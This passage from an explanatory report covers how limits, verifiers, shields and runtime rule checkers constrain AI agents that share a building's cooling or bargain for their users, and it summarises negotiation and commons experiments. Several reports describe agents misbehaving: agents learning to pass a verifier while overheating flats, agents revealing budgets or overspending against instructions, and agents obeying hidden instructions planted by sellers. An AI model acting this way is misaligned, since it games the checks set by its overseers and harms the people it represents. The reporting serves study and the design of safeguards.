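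The cooling penalty avoids this problem because it counts only the shortfall below 20 kW, and Ramirez and colleagues do not extend their criticism to penalties on violations alone. They also argue that lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning, while relaxing a stated limit is a visible change that people can contest, which still seems to apply here. If the operator cut the penalty from 2 points to 0.5, the flats would get nothing even on the ordinary day, but the operator could still truthfully report that its software includes a 20 kW minimum for them. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may be better for soft preferences, which would include the office staff's wish for 22 degrees instead of 25.

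### When every agent obeys and the limit still breaks

A limit on each agent may not protect the building as a whole. Suppose the chillers are delivering 80 of their 100 kW, and each agent may take only spare cooling. The shop's agent and the office's agent check at the same moment. Each finds 20 kW spare and takes 15, so demand rises to 110 kW. If the shortage reduces everyone's supply in proportion, flats that were drawing 20 kW now get about 18. Both agents obeyed the rule, so inspecting either one alone would reveal no fault. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) conclude on theoretical grounds that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe together.

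Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, calls this failure stale authorization, because a system acts on a permission after the facts behind it have changed. In one test, 256 requests competed for a budget that could cover 50 transfers. Systems that checked each request separately let through about 80. Systems that tied each check to its transfer, so that no other request could use the same money in between, let through exactly 50. The test used scripted requests to a prototype, without language models, but the error comes from timing, not from how capable the agents are.

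In the building, the first agent's check could reserve its 15 kW immediately, leaving the second agent only 5 kW. Reservations also matter when a person has to approve an action. In another of Peng's tests, systems that checked the budget again after approval stayed within it, but they had to reject every approved transfer because competing requests had used the money while the person was deciding. With reservations, all the approved transfers could still go ahead. The drawback for cooling is that the 15 kW may sit unused on a hot afternoon if a manager takes half an hour to answer.

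Designers who don't want every agent to depend on a shared record can give each one a rule that is safe whatever the others do. With 20 kW free, capping each of the two agents at 10 kW would work, but the shop couldn't take 15 kW even if the office needed none. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example of this loss. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe result is that both choose 1. If each must be safe without knowing the other's choice, both have to choose 0, but once the second agent commits to 0, the first can safely choose 1. The paper's method checks a complete set of such commitments before any agent relies on them. However, it assumes that the agents share one team objective, which the shop's agent and the flats' agent don't.

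Individual caps also raise the question of how to divide capacity fairly. *Fair Dynamic Operating Envelopes using Distributed Multi-Period Optimal Power Flow* (Quessongo, 2026) simulated limits on how much renewable power customers could export to a local network. When the limits reflected only technical constraints, customers lost 2.09 megawatt-hours of output in a day, and those in electrically favourable places could do better than others. Sharing the losses more evenly raised the total loss to 5.77 megawatt-hours.

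Prices can synchronise agents that have no shared limit to check. *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (Hein, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) simulated a rural German network in which 30% of connections had an electric car and 30% had a heat pump. Every device stayed within its own limits and bought electricity when it was cheapest. Because they all responded to the same prices, they drove the local transformer to 253% of its rated capacity in a winter week. Without any optimisation, cars that started charging at random times in the evening produced a peak of 79%. A central plan that minimised the peak kept it to 38%, while one that minimised cost under a transformer limit reached 102%.

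The 253% figure is probably an extreme case, because Hein and colleagues deliberately gave the heat pumps identical, oversized ratings, which made them more likely to run at the same time. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) argues that simulations overstate the peaks from home batteries when they ignore how demand changes the price. Still, an operator can't rely on each device's compliance to protect the transformer, and the more reliable remedies in the simulation required someone to plan for all the devices at once.

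### Blocking an action or punishing it afterwards

The designer must also decide when to apply a limit. Researchers who study norm-governed systems, in which software agents act under explicit obligations and prohibitions, distinguish regimentation, which makes a violation impossible, from enforcement, which detects violations and punishes them. *Governing Governance* (2017) illustrates enforcement with a train passenger who can board without a ticket but faces a fine and then removal from the train. A locked barrier that kept passengers without tickets from boarding would be regimentation.

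Blocking reduces the agents' autonomy, as *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) observes, and makes no allowance for emergencies. *Governing Governance* gives the example of a driver with an urgent reason to exceed the speed limit. In the building, a rule against cutting the flats' cooling could stop a technician from shutting down a chiller that is leaking refrigerant.

Punishment permits exceptions, but it works like a penalty that applies only when a breach is detected. If audits detect only a quarter of breaches, a fine of 2 points per kilowatt averages 0.5, which is too little to protect the flats even on the ordinary day. The agents could police each other. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) proposes software that can identify a violation, choose a suitable sanction and apply it. The flats' agent might refuse to trade with the shop's agent next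 time, but this would have little effect if the residents had nothing the shop wanted. Any fine imposed the next day would also come too late to keep the elderly father cool.

In shielded reinforcement learning, a separate component called a shield blocks unsafe actions before they happen. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trying actions and adjusting to the rewards it receives, so without a shield it might overheat the flats before learning to avoid doing so. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes one version that offers the agent only safe actions and another that checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that applies the first version at every step of training, in small simulated worlds. For several agents, ElSayed-Aly, Ehlers and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent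 Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, tested a single shield that checks all the agents' actions jointly and a set of shields that each cover part of the situation. Both kept the agents safe during learning, and the set of shields worked better with larger numbers of agents.

Replacing an action can waste value. The review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) lists a correction method that moves a forbidden action to the nearest permitted one. On the busy day, the agent would propose 40 kW for the shop, 60 for the office and none for the flats. The nearest permitted division takes 10 kW from each business and is worth 490 points. An agent that accounted for the limit from the start would find the division worth 500.

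Agents built on language models need a different kind of check because they may receive their limits as written instructions. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) warns that such a limit can stop constraining agents as they summarise their context and delegate work, even if it still appears in the original instructions. A runtime rule checker keeps the limit outside the model. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes one called AgentSpec, whose rules have a trigger, a condition and a response. In the building, the trigger could be a new division of cooling, the condition could be that the flats get less than 20 kW, and the response could be to block that division.

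*NOMOS* (2026) presents a checker that translates written policies into rules of this kind. When it blocks an action, it reports the rule and the policy clause behind that rule so that the agent can try something else. It accepts facts only from the user and the agent's tool results, so an agent can't get permission by claiming that the tenants have agreed.

The benefits of such checks vary. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that blocking actions in advance can increase the number of tasks an agent completes, because it prevents unrecoverable errors. But *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* found no significant effect from the checks it measured.

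### A constitution for a building

Ghoroghi's 2026 design for an office building combines blocking and auditing. Nobody has deployed it, and the values in his example are illustrative.

The building has two tiers of rules. The parties can change the ordinary rules, such as the comfort range of 21 to 26 degrees and the payments for reducing demand, by logged consent. The higher tier contains entrenched rules, which no deal between two parties can override. These are the 28-degree limit in occupied rooms, the safe operating range of the chillers, the maximum power the building may draw, and a carbon account. The tenants' agent has delegated authority over only the comfort range.

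A verifier is a component, separate from the agents, that checks their proposed actions and can block them before they take effect. In Ghoroghi's design, every command to the equipment must pass through the verifier. It predicts the result of each command with a simplified model of how heat moves through the building, because a full simulation would take too long.

In the example, the network requests a 120 kW cut at 13:20:00 that afternoon, and the building has 60 seconds to commit. By 13:20:15, the tenants' agent has consented to a limit of 27 degrees, and the operator's agent has proposed raising the chilled water temperature by three degrees, which would cut demand by 150 kW. The operator's agent proposes a larger cut than the network requested because the payment grows with the reduction.

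The verifier predicts that the top floor will reach 27.5 degrees at 3:40 p.m., with a declared margin of error of one degree either way at 95% confidence. To check the entrenched ceiling, it uses the pessimistic end of that margin, 28.5 degrees, and refuses the proposal. The refusal lists the violated rules and the margin. The operator's agent then offers a smaller rise and plans to pre-cool the building from 1:30 p.m.

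| | First proposal | Revised proposal | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in chilled-water temperature | 3°C | 2°C | none stated |
| Reduction in demand | 150 kW | 120 kW | none stated |
| Predicted room temperature | 27.5°C | 26.9°C | 27°C, ordinary rule |
| Pessimistic room temperature | 28.5°C | 27.9°C | 28°C, entrenched rule |
| Verifier's decision | Refused at 13:20:19 | Accepted at 13:20:47 | |

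The exchange took 47 seconds. The entrenched rule required the operator's agent to find a different plan. If the rule had been a penalty instead, the agent could have weighed the penalty for the extra heat against the payment for another 30 kW, and might have gone ahead.

Ghoroghi's design blocks breaches of the temperature, equipment and power limits because the harm is immediate, the people affected can't renegotiate, and the verifier can check the limits in time. It audits the carbon account afterwards because one afternoon's emissions are small and forecasts of the grid's carbon emissions are less certain than the temperature model. A party that persistently exceeds its allowance loses reputation, then faces sanctions and possibly exclusion. A permanent log records the proposals, consents, refusals and measured results, and every party bound by the rules can inspect it.

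The accepted plan passes by only a tenth of a degree. With a margin of 1.2 degrees, its pessimistic temperature would be 28.1 and the verifier would refuse it too. Ghoroghi notes that real margins for this type of model are often larger than one degree. A working verifier might therefore block many of the deals that make the system attractive to the operator, giving the operator a reason to argue for a smaller margin.

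### Who chooses the limits and checks the verifier?

Ghoroghi leaves open how the building should choose its first ceiling. A statutory maximum or minimum temperature may settle part of the question. Otherwise, the first choice is unusually important because entrenched rules are hard to change. If a ceiling of 28 degrees turned out to be dangerous for some residents, lowering it would require the consent of every class of party, including the operator, which could lose payments as a result. The same consent rule that protects residents from a higher ceiling would therefore let the operator block a lower one. A designer could make it easier to tighten a safety limit than to relax it, although the operator might then demand more protection before joining.

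A hard limit can also serve someone other than the occupants. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026), the enforced limit makes the building fulfil the electricity network's requests, while the occupants' thermal comfort stays in the objective alongside cost. If a request conflicts with comfort, the system puts the request first. An engineer could call both this system and Ghoroghi's safe even though they protect different people.

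Ghoroghi wants the verifier's error margins to be published, an independent institution to audit it, and humans to decide appeals using its records. The audit has to cover more than average accuracy. If the model underestimates the heat in west-facing flats late in the day, an operator's agent may learn to propose plans that pass the check but overheat those flats. Ghoroghi expects strategic agents to exploit such weaknesses. He also wants a record of every change to the code, since someone could otherwise defeat an entrenched rule by secretly altering the software that enforces it. The auditor's independence will depend on who appoints and pays it, and the operator is the party most likely to be able to fund it.

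Humans can't decide an appeal within a 60-second deadline. By the time they rule, an operator contesting a refusal may have lost that afternoon's payment, and a resident contesting a permission has probably already endured the heat. In the worked example, the operator is due compensation if the verifier blocks a proposal by mistake. Ghoroghi leaves it as a research question what remedy people should get when the verifier wrongly exposes them to harm, though their loss may be harder to reverse than the operator's.

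### Errors, conflicts and rights that sensors miss

The verifier can block a safe plan or permit a dangerous one. With a wider margin, it permits fewer dangerous plans but blocks more safe ones, so choosing the margin partly determines who bears the errors. The same choice arises when information is missing. As *NOMOS* explains, a prohibition lets an action through if the relevant fact is absent, while a precondition blocks the action until the fact is available. If the temperature sensor in a flat fails, a rule that forbids reducing the cooling when the flat is above 28 degrees would allow the reduction, while a rule that requires a reading below 28 degrees first would block it.

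Blocking by default isn't always safer, though. If the same missing reading blocked a command to increase the cooling, the residents would be worse off. A shield with an inaccurate model can also discard the best safe actions, as *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) points out. Crude checks cause a similar problem. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes checks that react to any change in the data from checks on the facts that make an action valid. A verifier that withdrew permission whenever a temperature reading changed would block nearly everything, so it should check whether the change puts the ceiling at risk.

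The limit may be impossible to meet. For example, if a fault cuts the chillers' output to 15 kW, the flats can't get 20 kW. Refusing every proposal would leave the equipment running on its last command, which might be worse than any of the proposals. The system therefore needs a fallback, such as giving all 15 kW to the flats. Even then, a rule that minimises the total shortfall doesn't determine how the residents share it, because five households that are each 1 kW short count the same as one household that is 5 kW short.

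Limits can also conflict. In a heatwave, keeping every room below 28 degrees might require more power than the building's connection allows. Ghoroghi's priority rule doesn't settle this, because it only puts entrenched rules above ordinary ones and both limits are entrenched. He wants an explicit order that people can challenge, but leaves the method for setting it to future research. Putting the residents' temperature first could overload the connection, which could cut the supply and stop the cooling altogether. The right order may depend on how long the overload lasts and what the equipment can tolerate.

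Other rights are difficult to turn into limits. Ghoroghi's verifier checks temperature, equipment safety, power and carbon. It can't measure whether a resident had a fair hearing, whether the operator treated her with respect, or whether she felt free to refuse the price she accepted for a warmer flat. Lawyers often leave terms such as "reasonable" open on purpose, so that a court can consider circumstances nobody foresaw. A programmer who replaces such a term with a number makes it enforceable within seconds but may lose the part that mattered to the tenant. Even temperature is only a proxy for what the ceiling is meant to protect, since a flat at 27.9 degrees can pass the check and still harm an ill visitor.

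### Tenants with agents they did not choose

The ceiling has a clear advantage over representation because it protects the residents even if their agent represents them poorly or serves someone else's interests. Below the ceiling, they depend on that agent. In the worked example, the tenants' agent agrees within 15 seconds to an extra degree on behalf of everyone in the building, and no tenant needs to know. If the landlord configured the agent, he may have set it to accept every offer.

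The limit on the agent's delegated authority keeps the damage to one degree per event, but there could be an event every hot afternoon. The tenants could discover this pattern from the log if they had the time and knowledge to read it. The building would also need a rule about who receives the compensation, or the landlord could collect the money while the tenants put up with the heat.

Ghoroghi says the design must include ways for people to consent, contest decisions and leave. Leaving is the hardest of these to provide. A tenant can dismiss her agent, but she still shares the building's chillers, and the temperature in her flat will depend on the deals the remaining agents make. Unless the building offers her another representative or a direct vote, dismissing a bad agent could leave her with less influence than before.

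## Experiments with agents that negotiate

Where no hard limit applies, residents depend on what their agent can negotiate. An agent that bargains well could get them the cooler flat or lower bill they prefer. But agents can also agree on terms that give residents little of what they wanted. Researchers have tested both possibilities, almost entirely in simulation.

### A cost agent against a resilience agent

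*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, describes an experiment in which two agents had conflicting goals for a simulated power network. The network was a standard test model with 123 connection points, known as buses, to which the researchers added two diesel generators, two batteries and some solar power. In the evening hour they simulated, electricity from the wider grid was expensive. The cost agent therefore proposed running the generators at 0.6 megawatts (MW) and discharging the batteries at 0.3375 MW. To keep reserves, the resilience agent proposed leaving the generators off and charging the batteries at 0.3375 MW.

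Both agents ran on a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, and neither had to reveal its objective. The researchers ran 20 trials of each of three methods: the agents negotiated directly, worked through a mediator that was also a language model, or sent their proposals to a fixed procedure.

The fixed procedure begins with the average of the two opening proposals, which it calls the centre. Each agent then makes a new proposal, and the procedure calculates a weighted average of these. An agent's weight is

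*distance from its opening proposal to the last centre ÷ distance from its new proposal to the last centre*.

An agent that halves its distance from the centre gets a weight of 2, and one that doesn't move keeps a weight of 1. If an agent accepts the centre exactly, its weight becomes infinite and the negotiation ends there.

With discharging counted as positive, the opening proposals are (0.6, 0.3375) and (0, −0.3375), so the first centre is (0.3, 0). Suppose that the cost agent reduces generation to 0.3 MW but doesn't move on the batteries, and the resilience agent concedes nothing:

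- The cost agent's opening proposal was √(0.3² + 0.3375²) = 0.452 from the centre. Its new one is 0.3375 away, so its weight is 0.452 ÷ 0.3375 = 1.34.
- The new centre for generation is (1.34 × 0.3 + 1 × 0) ÷ 2.34 = 0.17 MW.
- The new centre for the batteries is (1.34 × 0.3375 − 1 × 0.3375) ÷ 2.34 = 0.05 MW.

With equal weights, the new centre would have been (0.15, 0). The cost agent conceded on the generators and, as a result, gained on the batteries, where it conceded nothing. In this way, agents can trade what matters least to them for what matters most.

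However, the formula measures how far an agent moves, not how much the move burdens its principal. A shop that can easily dim its lights and turn down its cooling would gain weight, while residents who need their 20 kW to stay safe can concede little. Agents also have another incentive to misreport, because an exaggerated opening demand makes their later concessions look larger.

| Method | Rounds in the trial shown | Cost agent's average score | Resilience agent's average score |
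|---|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 5 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 9 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | No agreement within 10 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Average of the opening proposals | None needed | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The scores are averages over 20 trials, where 1 is the best result for that agent and 0 is the worst. The round counts come from one randomly chosen trial of each method, so they are weak evidence about which method is usually fastest. In the trial that ended without agreement, the resilience agent became steadily less flexible because it would not let the batteries switch from charging to discharging. The procedure then imposed its last weighted average, so the agent could not veto the outcome by refusing to agree.

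Poudel and colleagues call a result fair if both agents fall about equally short of their best outcomes. They found that direct negotiation produced efficient results, meaning neither agent could have done better without the other doing worse, but these results varied widely and were often lopsided. The more structured methods were fairer and more consistent but less efficient. The average scores don't show this difference in fairness, since the gap between the two agents is 0.07 for both direct negotiation and the fixed procedure, and 0.12 for the mediator. Results that favour different agents in different trials can cancel out in an average.

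Neither the agents nor anyone else in the experiment represented the residents' wishes, which might have included cheap electricity, full batteries in case of a power cut, or less diesel smoke. A fair split between the two agents therefore doesn't show whether the residents would have considered it fair.

### Light, heat and the time to run a washing machine

Mandaric, Keselj Dilberovic and Jezic (2024), in *A Multi-Agent System for Service Provisioning in an Internet-of-Things Smart Space*, give each person in a room an agent that negotiates the lighting. The agent knows the person's preferred brightness, *m*, and a flexibility figure, *s*. The person's satisfaction with a brightness *x* is

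*exp(−(x − m)² ÷ 2s²)*.

Satisfaction equals 1 at the preferred brightness and falls to about 0.61 when the light is *s* away from it. It falls more slowly for flexible people.

Each agent starts by offering to accept any brightness within *s* of its person's preference. If these ranges don't all overlap, the agent whose range overlaps with the fewest others usually has to widen its own. In a tie, the more flexible agent tends to give way, although the design is meant to keep this from happening every time. This continues until one agent proposes a brightness that all the others accept. If the agents run out of rounds, another agent calculates a compromise.

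The researchers worked through examples with three, four and six invented users. In the example with four, the agents agreed on a brightness of 72. Applying the satisfaction formula to that result, and to a brightness of 60 for comparison, gives these scores:

| User | Preferred brightness | Flexibility | Satisfaction at 72 | Satisfaction at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
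| 2 | 44 | 20 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 80 | 9 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 60 | 4 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

All four agents accepted a brightness of 72, although it gave two of the four users almost no satisfaction. The rules made the agents widen their ranges until they could agree, whether or not the result suited their users. A simple average of the four preferences would have given nearly the same brightness, 69.75, without any negotiation.

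A brightness of 60 gives a higher total but leaves two users with very little. Mandaric and colleagues reject the total as a test of success because, when two people want very different settings, it can favour satisfying one completely and ignoring the other. Instead, they compare the chosen setting with each person's preference, taking flexibility into account. They report smaller deviations than in their earlier centralised system but give no figures. No real people took part, so the examples show how the rules work but not whether anyone would accept the chosen brightness.

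*Negotiating Comfort* simulates a building with 116 residents, using winter weather data from Ankara. The 34 family representatives each submit a temperature and the building averages them, so the residents don't bargain directly, despite the title. The building stayed at 21 or 22 degrees whatever mix of personalities the researchers chose. Average happiness ranged from 86 to 91 on a 100-point scale, which looks like a success.

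Results varied widely around the average. Residents who preferred more than 27 degrees were 13.6 points less happy than those with neutral or cooler preferences, after adjusting for requested temperature and personality. Selfless residents were 2.7 points less happy than selfish ones, and assertive residents were 3.2 points happier than passive ones. If real agents behaved similarly, a person with a considerate agent might end up less comfortable than a neighbour with a pushy one.

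However, a language model generated both the votes and the happiness scores, under instructions that happiness rises when the temperature is close to a resident's preference. These instructions partly determined that residents who wanted more heat would be dissatisfied. The study did not measure fairness separately and involved no real residents.

Khalid and Pournaras (2025), in *Cooperative Flexibility Exchange*, measured fairness more directly. They simulated 1,000 households, each with an agent that chose one of ten plans for using electricity over 12 hours. One plan was the household's favourite, and the others moved its electricity use to different times. Each agent first chose a plan by weighing its household's discomfort against the needs of the grid. The agents could then exchange five-minute slots. If one household was due to use more electricity than it wanted in a slot and another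 was due to use less than it wanted, they could swap amounts without changing total demand.

When the agents initially put the grid's needs first, more than 80% of them could gain from an exchange, and about 60% found a partner. With 80% of households taking part, average comfort rose by 0.065 on a scale where a perfect match with the preferred plan scores 1, and the cost to the grid didn't change.

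The design forbids swaps that make either household less comfortable, but its test doesn't rule them out. The agent that receives a request checks only that its household doesn't already have its preferred amount in that slot. If a household wants 2 units and has 3, its agent could accept a swap that leaves it with 5, tripling the mismatch. Average comfort can still rise if the other household gains more than this one loses.

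Khalid and Pournaras measured unfairness by the standard deviation of the households' discomfort and by its Gini coefficient, which shows how concentrated the discomfort is in a few households. The exchange improved the standard deviation throughout and the Gini coefficient in most cases, but the Gini coefficient got worse when the agents put more weight on their own households' comfort.

For example, suppose that four households have discomforts of 2, 4, 4 and 6. If these fall to 0, 0, 0 and 2, the standard deviation drops from 1.4 to 0.9, but the Gini coefficient rises from 0.19 to 0.75. Everyone is better off, but one household now bears all the remaining discomfort. Whoever chooses the measure can therefore influence whether the system looks fair.

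A household's outcome also depended on where its agent sat in the branching structure the agents used to coordinate. When the agents were more selfish, those near the top came close to their best plans while many at the bottom had fewer chances to improve theirs, regardless of whose need was greater. The households' data came from a simulation of electricity demand, so the experiment can't show whether real people would find the swaps convenient.

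### When one side has a better agent

The agents in these experiments had different goals but mostly similar abilities. In a real building, the operator might use an expensive model while a tenant uses a free one. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested what a gap in ability could cost by having language models negotiate the prices of electronics, vehicles and property. The seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget and instructions to get the lowest price.

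In the baseline, DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, acted for both sides. The researchers then replaced one side's agent with each of three weaker models and compared the 39 deals that every pairing completed.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Change in average price from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Strong | 1.1% to 2.1% higher |
| Strong | Weaker | 6.9% to 14.1% lower |

Sellers lost more money than buyers did by having the weaker agent. In the wider experiment, changing the buyer's model against one weak seller altered the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while changing the seller's model against a weak buyer altered it by up to 14.9 points. This could matter to tenants who accept a warmer room for compensation, since they are sellers. But the percentages may not apply to cooling. The average price in the baseline was about $1.4 million, so expensive property probably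 dominated the results.

Weaker agents also broke their instructions more often. The worst model exceeded the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases overall, compared with less than 1% for the best. The problem was worse when the budget was low, which would put the greatest risk on people with the least money. A payment system that blocks purchases over the budget would protect buyers better than an instruction not to overspend.

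Some agents with large budgets revealed them when the seller asked, although they had been instructed not to unless necessary, and then agreed to pay more than the retail price. Agents also bargained less hard when they had more to spend. A tenant who authorised her agent to pay up to a certain amount for extra cooling might therefore pay close to that amount, even if a lower offer would have worked. These models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes, but even if both sides used better models, the side with the stronger one would still have an advantage.

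Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested unequal agents with real people's belongings. The company interviewed participants about what they wanted to buy and sell, then gave each one an agent with instructions based on the answers. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports 69 participants, all Anthropic employees. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, the agents made 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. The employees then met and exchanged the goods.

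The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, each participant in the other two had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Random assignment makes it easier to attribute a difference in results to the model, because people with more desirable belongings were no more likely to get the stronger model.

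VPN Central reports that people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals on average than people with a Haiku agent. Enterprise DNA's summary for businesses reports that the same item earned its seller $2.68 more with Opus than with Haiku, which is about 12% of the average deal (about $22 across 186 deals).

ForkLog reports that participants were broadly satisfied, and according to The Decoder's headline, the losers didn't even notice. This is a problem for any building that relies on complaints to find agents that represent tenants badly, because a tenant can see the compensation she received but not what a better agent would have won.

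The experiment is closer to real life than the simulations because people supplied their own preferences and goods. But the participants worked for the company that made the agents, and a poor price for a snowboard is much less serious than a dangerously hot flat. Only one of the four markets determined who received what, so at least one of the two mixed markets had no practical consequences.

An agent can also fail the person it represents before any bargaining begins. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market, in which agents for invented customers looked for restaurants or building contractors and dealt with the businesses' agents. The researchers scored each purchase by the value of meeting the customer's request, minus the price. Some models came close to the highest possible total when the customers' agents received only the three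 best matches, but they did less well with more realistic searches.

When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, the least affected model, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. The third offer usually had little or no chance. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If tenants' agents behaved this way, an operator could get a poor cooling plan accepted by sending it before anyone could suggest a better one. A building could reduce this risk by collecting all the plans and releasing them together.

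Some businesses in the simulation used false awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to attract customers' agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, but some other models sent all their payments to businesses that used hidden instructions. A tenant with a weaker agent could therefore lose because the agent acts on a false claim, even if that agent haggles well.

### Would personal agents help everyone?

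The case for personal agents is that bargaining normally takes too much time. Bansal and colleagues point out that businesses often don't advertise every option, and that customers may have to phone to learn about the rest. Agents can ask with very little effort. Few residents would spend an hour negotiating over half an hour of cooling, but an agent could do it every afternoon. It could negotiate as easily for a subtenant as for a company, and could arrange trades that people wouldn't otherwise think worth the effort.

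The economist Ronald Coase gave a more general version of this argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). If bargaining cost nothing, people could trade until a resource reached those who valued it most, whoever owned it at the start. But the initial ownership would still determine who paid whom. Suppose that the flats own 20 kW of cooling, which the residents value at 2 points per kW and the office values at 3. The office could buy it for 2.5 points per kW, giving the residents 50 points. If the office owned the cooling instead, it would keep it, because the residents would pay at most 2 points per kW, and they would receive nothing.

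Here the sale would also leave the flats dangerously hot. Easy bargaining gives residents more opportunities to sell a protection they need, so a hard limit matters more. Easy bargaining also wouldn't guarantee that every worthwhile trade took place, because the problem Myerson and Satterthwaite identified would remain.

Critics can also object that personal agents would turn differences in wealth into differences in bargaining power. Zhu and colleagues warn about consumers using small models on their own devices to negotiate with large merchants' more capable models. Their results and those of *Project Deal* support this concern, although how much the weaker side lost depended on the models and on whether it was buying or selling. Small losses could add up if an agent negotiated every day.

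A building could give everyone the same model, as Anthropic did in two of its markets. This would remove the advantage of having a better model, but the operator would still have better information. The operator's agent would know how much the electricity network was paying for reduced demand, while the tenants' agents might have to guess. Bansal and colleagues suggest keeping people involved in high-stakes transactions, which would help with a new lease but not with a deal that must close in 60 seconds.

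Even if everyone in a negotiation had a good agent, people without one would be left out. All 69 participants in *Project Deal* had an agent, as did every simulated customer and household in the other experiments, so none of this research tests what happens to someone like the elderly father visiting one of the flats. In the electricity exchange, someone who stayed out would miss the gains but keep their original plan, because every swap was between willing participants. But when agents divide a fixed amount of cooling, they can reach an agreement at the expense of someone who isn't represented.

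The building could assign each flat a default agent, which might protect the father if it knew that he was there and that heat was dangerous for him. But the agent would need to collect information about his health, which he might reasonably refuse to give. A temperature limit would not require that information.

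## Experiments with agents in conflict over a common resource

When several agents draw on one pool, each can take what its principal wants without first reaching a deal, as negotiating agents must. The harm appears only later, when the pool runs low. People have long faced this problem with fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Researchers who put software agents in the same position often start from the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied communities that had solved it.

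### Ostrom's principles for people and for software

Ostrom found communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the United States that managed common resources without privatising them or handing them to a central authority, though other communities failed. Game theorists had predicted that self-interested users would exhaust a common resource, even though they would all lose. In 1990, Ostrom set out eight principles for arrangements that last, and each has a counterpart in the building with 100 kW of cooling.

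| Ostrom's principle | A possible version for the building |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | The rules state whether subtenants and visitors are entitled to cooling |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Shares differ between hot and mild days |
| The people affected help to change the rules | Tenants vote on the temperature range |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Tenants appoint whoever audits the meters |
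| Graduated sanctions | A first breach brings a warning, a later one a fine |
| Fast, cheap ways to resolve conflicts | An overheated tenant gets a hearing the same day |
| Outside authorities don't challenge the users' arrangements | The electricity network can't cancel the building's rules |
| Larger systems contain smaller ones | Each floor settles its own disputes first |

*Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) translates six of the eight into a logical language that tracks how actions change what is true over time. The framework distinguishes between what an agent can physically do, what it is permitted to do, and what official decisions its role gives it the power to make. For example, the operator's agent may be physically able to close the valve to the flats at any moment, but under such rules, closing it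 wouldn't change the flats' official share, and a monitor could recognise the act as a violation.

Pitt and colleagues reported that the principles helped simulated institutions last and keep their members. They concluded that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting electronic institutions of this kind, but their evidence comes from software in a testbed. They also considered the best division of the resource less important than whether the arrangement lasted, yet an arrangement could last for years while giving the flats too little cooling.

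The software version also changes who votes. In Ostrom's communities, the people who vote on a rule are the ones who get too little of the resource if the rule is bad. In the software version, agents vote, and a tenant benefits only if her agent votes as she would have.

### Lakes, batteries and large groups

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a simulation in which agents based on language models share a renewable stock, such as the fish in a lake. The agents harvest, talk to each other and reflect before the next round. In GovSim and several later experiments, whatever remains after the harvest doubles, up to the lake's capacity. If a full lake holds 100 units and the agents take 50, it refills completely. If they take 60, the remaining 40 grow back to only 80. Another harvest of 60 leaves 20, which grow to 40, and the third harvest empties the lake.

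*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that most groups in GovSim failed to preserve the stock. Groups cooperated better when a prompt told them what would happen if everybody fished more than a certain amount. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, object that such tests tell agents explicitly how their actions lead to rewards, which people seldom know. A model may also have learned the right answer to a standard game from its training data. In their own simulation, agents have to infer the consequences from what happens, can give up some of their own rewards to punish each other, and vote on a shared norm. In a test of this design with simple rule-following agents, cooperation faded after the researchers switched off punishment in round 15.

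Newer models don't always deplete the shared fish stock. In one 2026 experiment with four equal agents, the stock survived all 12 rounds in 27 of 30 runs. In another, with five agents and plenty of fish, groups without any power to make rules avoided starvation in only 52.5% of runs. The two games reward restraint differently, so the gap between these figures is weak evidence about which models cooperate better.

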